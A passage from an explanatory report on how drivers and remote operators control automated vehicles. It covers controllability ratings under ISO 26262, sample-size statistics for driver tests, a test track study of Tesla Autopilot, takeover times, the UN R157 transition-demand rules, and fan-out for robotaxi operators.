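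According to Van Eikema Hommes, the most conservative choice when valid statistics on exposure and controllability don't exist is to rate a hazard by severity alone. The aviation standard DO-178C does this for software. Some people in the car industry object to the cost, while others reply that large production volumes would offset it. Ignoring controllability would also discard useful information, because a fault that nearly every driver corrects without thinking is less dangerous than one that nobody can correct. Where possible, collecting evidence about drivers makes more sense.

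Engineers need the evidence before they can easily get it, because drivers' reactions depend on the car's warnings and displays, which often do not exist yet when engineers rate the hazard. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), engineers rate a system without its internal safety mechanisms, and in practice they may rely on experienced testers' judgement along with statistical data. This is reasonable for a first estimate, but someone should check the estimate once there is a car to test.

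### Twenty drivers without a failure

European car manufacturers have a voluntary procedure for such checks. ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) came out of RESPONSE 3, an industry project that the European Commission co-funded. ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, in which the driver is always responsible. The code covers system limits and foreseeable misuse as well as faults. Developers can give final proof that drivers can control a system in three ways: a direct recommendation from the development team, a judgement by an interdisciplinary panel of experts, or a test with ordinary drivers. A newer code for automated driving, EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), also has a chapter on controllability and customer clinics.

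*Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* (Wiggerich, 2023) restates the rule for the test with ordinary drivers: if all 20 drivers in a representative sample can control the situation, then 85% of the driver population can too.

The figure of 85% follows from a calculation. If a share p of all drivers can control the failure, and the 20 drivers tested are a random sample and do not influence one another, the chance that all 20 succeed is p²⁰. For p = 0.85, this is about 0.039. A system that only 85% of drivers can control would pass about 4 tests in 100, and a worse system would pass fewer. Since 3.9% is less than 5%, a tester who sees 20 successes can say with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 85%. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many tests, not the probability that this particular system is good enough.

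For any other target p, the tester needs the smallest sample size n for which pⁿ is at most 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p. The last column of the table gives the sample size needed if the tester decides in advance to allow one failure.

| Share of drivers the test should support | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
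| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Twenty drivers is therefore one more than the rule requires. But 85% is below the 90% threshold for class C2. Engineers still commonly accept 20 successes as evidence for C2, although statistically 29 are needed. Supporting C1 requires a sample of 299, which is probably why hardly anyone would try to prove C1 this way.

A tester has to choose the sample size and the number of permitted failures before the test. Suppose one of 20 drivers fails, and the tester then adds ten more and accepts 29 successes in 30 as a pass. The system now has two chances to pass. If 85% of all drivers can control the failure, the system's chance of passing rises from 3.9% to 6.6%, so the tester can no longer claim 95% confidence. The same problem arises when a manufacturer responds to each failed test by changing a warning sound slightly and repeating the whole test.

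The rule can also fail good systems. If 95% of drivers can cope, all 20 will succeed in only 36% of tests, and even at 99%, about 18% of tests will include a failure. Westerhuis and colleagues write that testers must balance two risks, because wrongly passing an unsafe system endangers people on the road, while wrongly failing a safe one costs the manufacturer money. They suggest that a 5% risk of passing an unsafe system may be too high. For the 85% target, cutting that risk to 1% would raise the minimum sample from 19 drivers to 29, and cutting it to 0.1% would raise the minimum to 43.

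### Who takes the test, and how

The calculation holds only if the sample resembles the people who will use the car. Westerhuis and colleagues point out that licence holders vary greatly. Older drivers may perceive and react more slowly, but they tend to drive defensively and leave more distance. Younger drivers react faster but have less practice detecting hazards. Many people have never used the assistance systems in their own cars.

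Leaving one group out of the sample can greatly change the result. Suppose that 20% of drivers are over 70 and that 60% of them can control a certain fault, compared with 98% of everyone else. Overall, 90.4% of drivers can control the fault, and there is a 13% chance that all 20 drivers in a random sample would do so. If the tester recruited nobody over 70, the chance would be 67%. Success would be more convincing if the tester recruited only weaker drivers, but Westerhuis and colleagues note that it is hard to define who they are.

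Surprise is also hard to reproduce in a test. After one emergency, a driver expects another, so a tester can usually present a critical event to each person only once. Testing one driver 20 times therefore cannot replace testing 20 drivers. Even the first event is less surprising than a fault on the way to work, because people who know they are in a study may pay more attention than usual.

Experience with the system can also make a failure easier or harder to control. Westerhuis and colleagues cite a study by Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich in which drivers with more experience of automation more often looked away at other tasks for longer than two seconds. But in a simulator study by Kircher, Larsson and Hultgren, drivers who expected the automation to have difficulty took over before it reached its limit. A test with first-time users may therefore underestimate both inattention and how well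 people learn a system's limits. Testing both new and experienced users would be better, though it doubles the sample.

Testers must also decide where to stage the emergency. In a simulator, they can show every driver the same fault without danger, but drivers who know that a crash cannot hurt anyone may react differently. On a test track, they can use a real car in fairly controlled conditions. Public roads are the most realistic setting but the least controlled, and nobody can responsibly create emergencies there. A manufacturer could use a simulator while the design is still changing, then repeat the most important scenarios on a track with the finished car. If the results disagreed, those from the track should usually count for more.

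Using experts is cheaper than recruiting 299 drivers, but their judgements are not necessarily precise. In *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, Galaske, Farid and Bengler compared experts with ordinary participants in a vehicle simulator. The experts tended to be more critical, which errs on the side of safety, but their judgements varied as much as the other participants'. If one expert chooses C1 and another C2, the required ASIL can differ by one level, and RESPONSE 3 does not quantify what an expert review has to achieve.

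Experts can also rate what drivers actually did. In the takeover controllability rating, developed by Naujoks and colleagues in 2018, trained raters watch videos of drivers taking over from Level 3 automation and assess them in a standardised way. This can reveal problems that a collision count would miss, such as a driver avoiding an obstacle by swerving blindly into the next lane. But the rating covers only the transfer from automated to manual driving, so Wiggerich argues that testers would have to adapt it for Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be driving all along.

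### Tesla Autopilot on a German test track

Wiggerich, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), wanted a test that consumer organisations and approval authorities could use on Level 2 systems. The European car-safety programme Euro NCAP had graded such systems in 2018 and 2020. Its experts had assessed design features such as the status display and driver monitoring, but not how drivers behaved when the system reached its limits.

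The study had 39 participants, aged 19 to 68, none of whom had used systems such as adaptive cruise control before. They thought they were there to assess the use and comfort of a new car. Wiggerich randomly assigned 20 to drive a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and the other 19 to drive the same car manually. The Autopilot group first read an excerpt from the manual, which told them to keep their hands on the wheel, pay attention and intervene immediately at a system limit.

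Each participant followed a lead car around a 1.6-kilometre track for 14 laps, or about half an hour, with an experimenter in the passenger seat. Another experimenter then took a crash target out of a tent beside the track and put it in the middle of the lane. The lead car approached it at 60 km/h and swerved into the left lane about 15 metres, or one second, before reaching it. Autopilot could not avoid the target, so the driver had to brake or steer. The participant's car would issue a collision warning and brake automatically if the driver reacted too late, but at such a short following distance this was not enough to prevent a collision.

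To measure how close each driver came to the target, Wiggerich used the time to collision, which is the remaining distance divided by the speed of approach. He set three criteria and counted the test as failed if a group missed any of them:

- Every driver avoids the target.
- The group's average for the lowest time to collision is above 1 second.
- The experimenter in the car rates every driver's response below 7 on an 11-point scale of how critical it was.

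| Result | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual driving (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the target | 3 | 0 |
| Average lowest time to collision | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
| Drivers whose time to collision fell below 1 s | 50% | 0% |
| Responses that the experimenter rated as critical or dangerous | 20% | 0% |

The manual drivers met all three criteria. The Autopilot group narrowly met the criterion for average time to collision and failed the other two. One Autopilot driver never came closer than 6.3 seconds to a collision, which raised the average considerably. Without this driver, it would have been almost exactly 1 second. An average is a poor safety criterion because one very cautious driver can offset several near misses, so Wiggerich suggests using the median or the lowest quarter of drivers instead.

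The difference in collisions is not statistically significant (p = .079), and the evidence may be even weaker than that, because the test Wiggerich used is unreliable with so few collisions. If three drivers were bound to crash and Autopilot made no difference, chance alone would put all three in the Autopilot group about 12% of the time. The evidence for a difference in time to collision is much stronger (p < .001).

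A sample can fail the RESPONSE 3 rule even if at least 85% of all drivers can control the failure. With 17 successes among 20 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the result neither justifies a better class than C3 nor rules one out. All 19 manual drivers succeeded, which is just enough to support the 85% claim. If the true share were only 85%, the chance of all 19 succeeding would be 0.85¹⁹, or about 0.046.

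Because the track was curved, the target was visible for at least 10 seconds before the car would have hit it. The study's most useful finding is that manual drivers often slowed down and increased their distance when the target first came into view, while most Autopilot drivers waited for the system to resolve the situation or warn them. Some manual drivers also changed lanes before the lead car did. Drivers in both groups had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, so a monitoring system that checked only hands and eyes would not have detected a problem. The Autopilot drivers may have failed at comprehension or projection rather than perception.

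Some of the difference in time to collision may come from the following distance alone. The experimenters had set Autopilot to its shortest following distance, and no participant changed it, whereas manual drivers kept their usual distance. A third group driving manually at Autopilot's following distance would show how much of the difference this explains. The experimenters had also asked the Autopilot group to use the system as much as possible, which may have discouraged them from braking early. Wiggerich notes that increasing the distance took several button presses, while braking switched off the assistance. Drivers on real roads face the same inconvenience, so this problem is part of the system and not only of the experiment.

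The results apply only to first-time users of one car with Autopilot software from 2021 (version 2021.4.18.2). Measuring how well drivers would cope with a current version or another manufacturer's system would require repeating the test with new drivers, because the original drivers now know about the tent. Each drive took about 35 minutes, so testing the 299 drivers needed to support C1 would take about 174 hours of driving for a single scenario. The next software update could then make the result obsolete.

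### When nobody is driving

A driverless car has no driver whose reactions can be tested, so the usual approach is to assume C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that controllability generally rises to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind, disabled or untrained and unable to control it. This seems too strict for some Level 3 faults, since the design relies on a user who is ready to take over, but it is reasonable for any fault that leaves no time to ask that user for help.

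In *Controllability and Driving Automation*, Shah and Ibarra (2025) point out that this cautious assumption leads to stricter requirements for parts unrelated to automated driving when the car drives itself, even though those parts work and fail in the same way when it doesn't. Their manufacturers can either treat the hazard as uncontrollable or rate the risk by another method and no longer comply with the standard. Shah and Ibarra would prefer a definition of controllability that also works without a human driver, but they warn that changing the definition must not introduce new risks.

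A manufacturer may also make the opposite mistake and keep an old rating that assumed a driver. Suppose that a pump boosts a car's brakes, and that drivers can easily compensate for its failure by pressing the pedal harder. At S3, E4 and C1, the pump needs ASIL B. If a company turns the car into a driverless taxi, nobody can press the pedal harder, so the same failure becomes C3 and the pump needs ASIL D. The pump's documents may still list ASIL B, and an engineer who reads only that label will not see that the rating depended on a driver. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) therefore concludes that engineers must reanalyse every existing part that the automated system relies on.

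A hazard rated C3 can still get a low safety level, because exposure also counts. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) examines emergency manoeuvres that an automated vehicle needs only in rare situations. Some of the hazards were rated ASIL A or needed no ASIL because exposure was so low. For example, a potentially fatal event rated E1 and C3 has a sum of 7, which gives only ASIL A. The paper concludes that the usual procedure cannot determine the safety goals for a function designed for rare events.

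### A proposal to replace the driver's reaction

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (June 2026), Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues proposed assessing driverless vehicles by two other properties, transferability and predictability. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry manufacturer Daimler Truck. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault can cause harm, without creating new hazards. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's actions before they have to commit to a response.

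Transferability has four classes. At T0, a redundant system takes over without interruption. At T1, the vehicle reliably reaches a place such as the shoulder. At T2, the fallback works only under some conditions or may merely stop the vehicle in its lane. At T3, the vehicle has no adequate fallback, or it stops somewhere unacceptably dangerous.

For predictability, engineers check whether the vehicle moves as people would expect in that setting, whether its intention becomes clear early enough, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or jerks without a visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 to P3. Shinde and colleagues then combine the two properties:

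C = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2, and 2 for P3. A vehicle with a reliable fallback (T1) that often confuses other road users (P2) would therefore get C2.

In the earlier example of the taxi behind the blind bend, the designers might have claimed T1 because the taxi was supposed to reach the shoulder. If tests showed that it regularly stopped behind bends on such roads, the evidence would support only T3. Shinde and colleagues would then reject the T1 claim for these conditions unless the designers improved the taxi or restricted where it may drive. Their proposal therefore considers where a vehicle stops as well as whether it stops.

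Testing a fallback is also easier than testing drivers in one respect, because engineers can inject the same fault thousands of times, whereas drivers would learn to expect it. About 3,000 runs without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, if the runs are independent and represent road conditions. Shinde and colleagues assign the transferability class by the lower confidence limit of the success rate, the same principle as in RESPONSE 3, but they do not set thresholds for the classes. Predictability still requires studies with human observers or a model of how people interpret the vehicle, so the problems of sampling and realism remain for that measure.

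Engineers could already consider predictability when they rate a hazard under the standard. Shinde and colleagues quote a definition of controllability that mentions only the driver, but the version that Van Eikema Hommes quotes includes people outside the car. Pedestrians have a better chance of getting out of a driverless car's way if they can tell that it is not going to stop.

Transferability is more problematic because engineers normally leave internal safety mechanisms, such as a fallback, out of the initial rating. If a vehicle were rated C0 because of an excellent fallback, the hazard would no longer need an ASIL, and the standard would no longer require engineers to develop that fallback rigorously. Shinde and colleagues recognise this danger and generally forbid manufacturers to count a fallback both in the rating and as a measure that meets the resulting requirements. They also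 describe the combined class as supplementary evidence that does not replace the ordinary rating, but elsewhere in the paper they associate a better combined class with a lower ASIL. Manufacturers would avoid this conflict if they kept C3 for the initial rating and used the transferability tests to show that the fallback meets the resulting requirements.

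## How long it takes to regain control

A Level 3 car relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over when it reaches a system limit, whereas a vehicle with a reliable fallback does not need the driver to react. Designers of Level 3 cars therefore have to decide how early to warn the driver. To help them, researchers have timed thousands of people resuming control, nearly all in simulators. They usually report the takeover time, which runs from the warning to the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. If there is no warning, it starts with the critical event, such as an obstacle coming into view.

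### The stages of a takeover

The first intervention comes fairly late in a longer sequence of steps. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) describe the driver's part as perceiving and processing the warning, choosing a response, moving hands and feet into position, and acting. The table also includes the driver's eyes returning to the road and the period after the first action.

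| Stage | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|
| The driver notices the warning | Time until the eyes leave the other task |
| The eyes return to the road | Time until the first look at the road |
| Hands and feet get ready | Time until the hands are on the wheel |
| Understanding returns | Mirror checks, or answers to questions about the traffic |
| The driver decides what to do | Nothing directly |
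| The driver first acts | Takeover time, for example until the wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% |
| Control becomes stable | Position in the lane, acceleration and distance to other vehicles |

The stages overlap, and drivers often act before they understand the situation. A driver can obey a warning to take the wheel without knowing anything about the traffic, so her hands can reach the wheel while she is still looking around. Finding out whether the next lane is free takes several glances, and judging how fast a car is approaching from behind takes even longer.

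Acting first works well when the right action is obvious. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues describe a BMW experiment on public roads in Phoenix, Arizona. A safety driver in the passenger seat pressed a button that made the car drift towards the hard shoulder, once with a warning and later without one. The 18 drivers whose videos the researchers could analyse reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and started steering almost as soon as they touched the wheel. They had little to work out, because a car drifting right had to be steered left and the safety driver had made sure no other vehicle was near.

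Even so, some drivers steered so strongly that the safety driver helped steady the car, and several crossed the lane marking with one wheel. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive. Drivers reacted faster when they had a warning. Practice cannot explain this, because the drift with the warning always came first.

### Measuring the quality of a takeover

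A short takeover time can be a sign of danger. A driver who swerves within a second to avoid a broken-down lorry may hit a car alongside. Zhang and colleagues note that in several studies, drivers who had little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering sharply.

To judge how well a driver regains control, researchers record how close the car came to a collision and how hard it braked or swerved. They can also check whether the driver looked in the mirrors before changing lanes, or have trained raters assess a video, as in the controllability rating described earlier. A warning that shows where the hazard is might improve these results, even though such warnings did not make drivers take over faster in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed.

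Waiting to understand the situation also has a price. Suppose a car travels at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second, towards a stationary obstacle 7 seconds away. If the driver starts braking t seconds after the warning, she has to slow down at an average of at least

a = v / (2 × (7 − t))

to stop in time, where v is the speed in metres per second. After 2 seconds, she needs 3.6 m/s², which is firm but comfortable enough. After 4 seconds she needs 6 m/s², and after 5 seconds 9 m/s², which is at or beyond what many cars can manage on a dry road. At 8 m/s², the last moment to start braking is 4.7 seconds after the warning.

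When a collision is 7 seconds away, researchers often call the time budget 7 seconds. A driver who can only brake has about 4.7 seconds to respond, and one who can steer around the obstacle may have slightly more. In the best takeover, the driver checks the road and mirrors for the first two or three seconds and then brakes moderately. Ranking drivers by takeover time alone would place her below one who swerved without looking.

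### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Many studies tested several conditions, such as drivers with and without a phone, which gave 520 average takeover times. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

The range is so wide because the tasks differed. In one study, people had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took 19.8 seconds.

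To find out what makes drivers regain control faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same study, so that everything else stayed the same.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
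| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Any takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning each come from five studies or fewer. A statistical model of all 520 averages that allowed for several factors at once gave smaller effects for some of them. In a typical urgent situation, holding a device raised the predicted time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, and removing the sound from the warning raised it to 2.66. The direction of these effects is fairly certain, but a designer should not treat 1.3 or 1.4 seconds as a fixed allowance.

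A handheld device probably delays drivers mainly because they have to put it down. In another experiment by Zhang and some of the same colleagues, drivers took longer to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. An equally absorbing film on a fixed screen would leave drivers' hands free but would not help them know what is on the road.

Drivers take over faster in urgent situations largely because they are more motivated to. Average takeover times were 2.25 seconds in highly urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Drivers with plenty of time use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. Age had no clear effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Motivation may explain this too, if cautious older drivers choose to take over sooner.

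Most of these averages are probably too low for a driver's first real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of them had already practised. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted, although these people would matter most on a real road. On the other hand, only five studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may feel less need to hurry.

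### Time to rebuild awareness, and evidence from the road

Westerhuis and colleagues point out that the time a driver needs to regain situation awareness varies with the traffic environment, which makes it difficult to set one criterion for every handover. A driver has little to take in on an empty motorway, but in dense traffic has to find out where the nearby vehicles are, how fast they are moving and what their drivers are about to do.

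Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews that offered rough thresholds. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, while Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds seemed adequate. Both reviews covered fewer than 20 studies, and neither figure directly measures how much drivers had understood by then.

Some newer evidence comes from "Wizard-of-Oz" studies on real roads, in which a hidden person drives a car that appears to drive itself. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, summarises several of them. People responded faster than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. But in a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers' visual attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds after a takeover to return to the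 level of ordinary manual driving. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 540 metres in that time.

The finding suggests that drivers keep adjusting long after their first action. The 15 seconds do not measure situation awareness, however, since a driver who looks away from the road ahead may be checking a mirror. To measure awareness directly, researchers could freeze a simulator 3, 7 or 15 seconds after the warning and ask drivers, as in SAGAT, where the surrounding cars are and which is about to change lanes.

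A person who has taken back control may still be confused about who is in control. A 2025 on-road study by Kim and colleagues found this problem, known as mode confusion, after drivers had taken over from Level 3 automation. A driver who believes the car is still steering may let go of the wheel again, and measuring takeover time would not detect this.

A November 2024 experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues examined how skilled people think during a takeover. Eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority sat in the back of a converted Renault with a dummy steering wheel and live video of the road ahead. They spoke their thoughts aloud while the car drove through real traffic jams and occasionally prompted them to take over. The assessors wanted to check their surroundings immediately and to know why the car was handing over control. They generally kept watching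 the road, although they were allowed to look away.

This is some evidence that good drivers treat awareness as part of the takeover, but we can infer little from it about ordinary owners. The assessors used the system only briefly, had an experimenter beside them and had to comment on what they saw, all of which would encourage them to stay attentive. An owner who has already used the system in many traffic jams might well be answering messages. Such owners may be hard to study for a while, because some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, high hardware costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

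### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

Regulators have had to choose a number despite this uncertainty. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without continuous input from the driver. These systems may operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop without the driver's help.

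The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand". Suppose a car reaches roadworks that its system cannot handle:

1. The car issues the demand as soon as it detects the roadworks. It shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also switches off any film or game on its built-in screens.
2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it normally must not stop during this phase unless the traffic or an obstacle requires it.
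3. After 4 seconds at the latest, the warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel.
4. If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It chooses the stopping place that carries the least risk in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.

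A car braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² stops in about 9 seconds and 163 metres. If it keeps its speed for the first 10 seconds after the demand to take over, it travels about 524 metres before it stops. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must therefore issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead to be able to stop before it gets there.

After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power supply, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds. It must also be able to stop without the driver when the lane is blocked, for example by a stationary lorry, at any speed at which the system may operate. The regulation therefore relies on the driver mainly to continue the journey when the system no longer can, although after a severe failure she may have to take over much sooner.

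The car must also check whether the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if she does not respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If she falls asleep just after giving the last signs, the car may therefore drive on for 45 seconds before the demand and at least another 10 before it begins to stop. At a constant 130 km/h, it covers almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable as long as the automation works, but if a severe failure occurred during that time, the driver would be asleep.

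During a transition demand, the car can hand over control once the driver is holding the steering wheel and appears attentive. Looking at the road or the mirrors counts as attentive, as does turning her head towards the driving task. The driver can also override the system, for example by steering. As in the Autopilot test, hands on the wheel and eyes on the road do not show that she understands the traffic.

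Responding quickly can even put the driver at a disadvantage. If she takes over after 3 seconds, she loses at least 7 seconds in which the car would have kept driving while she looked around. She then has to drive without continuous automated steering or speed control, though the car's emergency braking remains available. A driver who knows this could use the first few seconds to check the mirrors before taking the wheel, unless she has reason to hurry because of the warning or the road.

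Regulators have amended the text several times since 2023. According to GlobalAutoRegs' online record of the amendments, *UN R157* (2022), the first four supplements to the current version concern data storage, technical references, electromagnetic interference, lane changes and what happens when the engine restarts. Their summaries mention no change to the 4 or the 10 seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a British proposal from May 2026 as under review. It would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the approval authority, and these reports could eventually provide evidence about real takeovers. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in June 2026 regulators adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers automated driving systems more generally.

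### How many drivers are not ready in time

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how many drivers would not yet have acted when the warning becomes stronger or the car begins to stop. The estimate uses the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds and the standard deviation of 1.45 seconds from Zhang and colleagues. It assumes that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which suits human reactions because it has no negative times and a long tail of slow ones.

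The standard deviation describes how average takeover times vary between experimental conditions, while the estimate needs the variation between drivers. It is still a reasonable stand-in. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median takeover time, the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. A log-normal distribution with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds would have a similar standard deviation, about 1.4 seconds.

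With m for the mean and s for the standard deviation, the two parameters of the distribution are:

σ² = ln(1 + (s/m)²) = 0.25, so σ = 0.50

μ = ln m − σ²/2 = 0.876

The share of drivers who have not acted after t seconds is then 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The last column shows the same calculation for a mean of 3.61 seconds, the average across conditions with a handheld device, on the assumption that the spread grows in proportion to the mean.

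| Time since the warning | Distance covered at 130 km/h | Not yet acted, average condition | Not yet acted, handheld device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 144 m | 15% | 32% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.2% | 1.1% |

If 100,000 cars each issued one request a day, about 220 drivers a day would not act within 10 seconds in the average condition, and about 1,100 would not if they were all holding devices. The mean rises by only a third between the two columns, but the share of drivers who take more than 10 seconds rises fivefold.

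These small shares depend heavily on the assumed distribution. With a normal distribution and the same mean and standard deviation, only about one driver in four million would take longer than 10 seconds, compared with one in 460 under the log-normal distribution used here. The normal distribution would also imply that 3% of drivers respond before the warning, so it is the wrong choice. But nobody has shown that the log-normal distribution is accurate so far out in the tail, and it leaves out drivers who never respond. If 1% of drivers were asleep (an invented figure), the share who had not acted after 10 seconds would be 1.2% instead of 0.2%, and allowing 15 seconds would hardly reduce that share.

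### Why a mean cannot set the time budget

If a designer set the time budget at the mean of 2.72 seconds, about 40% of drivers would not have time even to begin to act. Adding a few seconds helps, but the mean does not show how many seconds are enough, because the accidents happen among the slowest drivers. For the obstacle 7 seconds away, 1.6% of drivers would not have acted before the collision. To stop in time, drivers have to start braking within 4.7 seconds, and 8.7% would not.

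The mean takeover time also changes with the time budget it is supposed to determine. A review by Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers used about 40% to 50% of the available time. If a manufacturer shortened the budget because its test drivers responded quickly, they would probably respond even faster in the next test, and the manufacturer could mistake this for proof that the shorter budget was safe. Drivers would have less time to check their mirrors and understand the traffic.

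Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to propose a general safe time budget. They recommend that researchers publish the time of every takeover, which would make the slow responses visible. They also recommend that engineers give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

A designer could instead start from the share of late drivers that is acceptable for the vehicle. If the car can reach the hard shoulder by itself, a driver who takes longer than the 10 seconds causes a delay and some risk from the stationary car. If it cannot stop safely, even 0.2% may be too many, and a test could hardly show that the true share is that low. By the reasoning behind the 20-driver rule, the test would need about 1,500 drivers, all responding in time to their first takeover.

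## Supervising many systems, or systems faster than people

A driver who takes over from a Level 3 car has to understand only one car, but a remote operator may be responsible for dozens and can attend to only one at a time. Companies want each operator to cover as many vehicles as possible, because automation saves little money if every machine needs its own person. Researchers who study how people work with robots have a simple formula for how many machines one operator can handle.

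### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it going again:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a driverless taxi runs for 9 minutes between requests for help and each request takes the operator 1 minute. Each taxi then takes 1 minute of her time in every 10, so ten taxis fill her time exactly. This number, the fan-out, is 9/1 + 1 = 10, where the added 1 is the taxi she is helping while the other nine drive.

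Measured fan-out is often small. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. By the formula, a robot that could plan took up 43% of the operator's time, and one that could not took up 60%. For simpler robots in a simulated search, Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They suspected that this limit depends heavily on the task.

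### Why the formula overstates capacity

The formula assumes that each request arrives just as the operator finishes the last, but real requests bunch together. The table shows what happens to the taxis in the example if requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, with the same averages of 9 minutes and 1 minute.

| Taxis per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she starts on a request | Taxis standing still, on average |
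|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 s | 0.7 |
| 7 | 64% | 58 s | 1.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 min 1 s | 2.5 |

With ten taxis, the number the formula allows, a taxi waits two minutes on average for one minute of help. The operator is still idle 17% of the time, so a manager who looked only at how busy she was might give her more taxis.

Switching also takes time. Before answering, the operator has to find out where this taxi is, what is around it and what it was trying to do, and her understanding of the previous taxi doesn't help. If that takes 30 seconds on top of the minute, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7. A test with a single robot would miss most of this delay because the operator would already know the scene. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, notes that many interfaces make the problem worse by splitting the information between camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which the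 operator has to combine in her head.

When one person supervises several machines, a machine may have to wait for input, and whether this matters depends on the machine. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots in parallel as they moved objects in cluttered scenes. This cut the person's time for twenty scenes from 100 minutes to at most 25, but the system waited about 15 seconds on average for human input, and the success rate was slightly lower. A warehouse operator might accept that, since a robot at a shelf can stand still for 15 seconds without harm, but a car in a traffic lane often can't.

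Several operators can share a fleet. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes giving each operator a fixed part of it. A common pool, where each request goes to whoever is free, copes better when requests happen to bunch together. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), which tested 14 pairs of operators with eight robots per pair, lists uneven workloads and uneven awareness among the problems of sharing. In a common pool, nobody may know that the same junction has already caused six requests.

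### What robotaxi operators see and do

Waymo, an Alphabet company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities with support from a shared pool of remote operators. When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it sends an operator a question. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the operator can view live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording to see how the situation arose. The operator answers the question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice.

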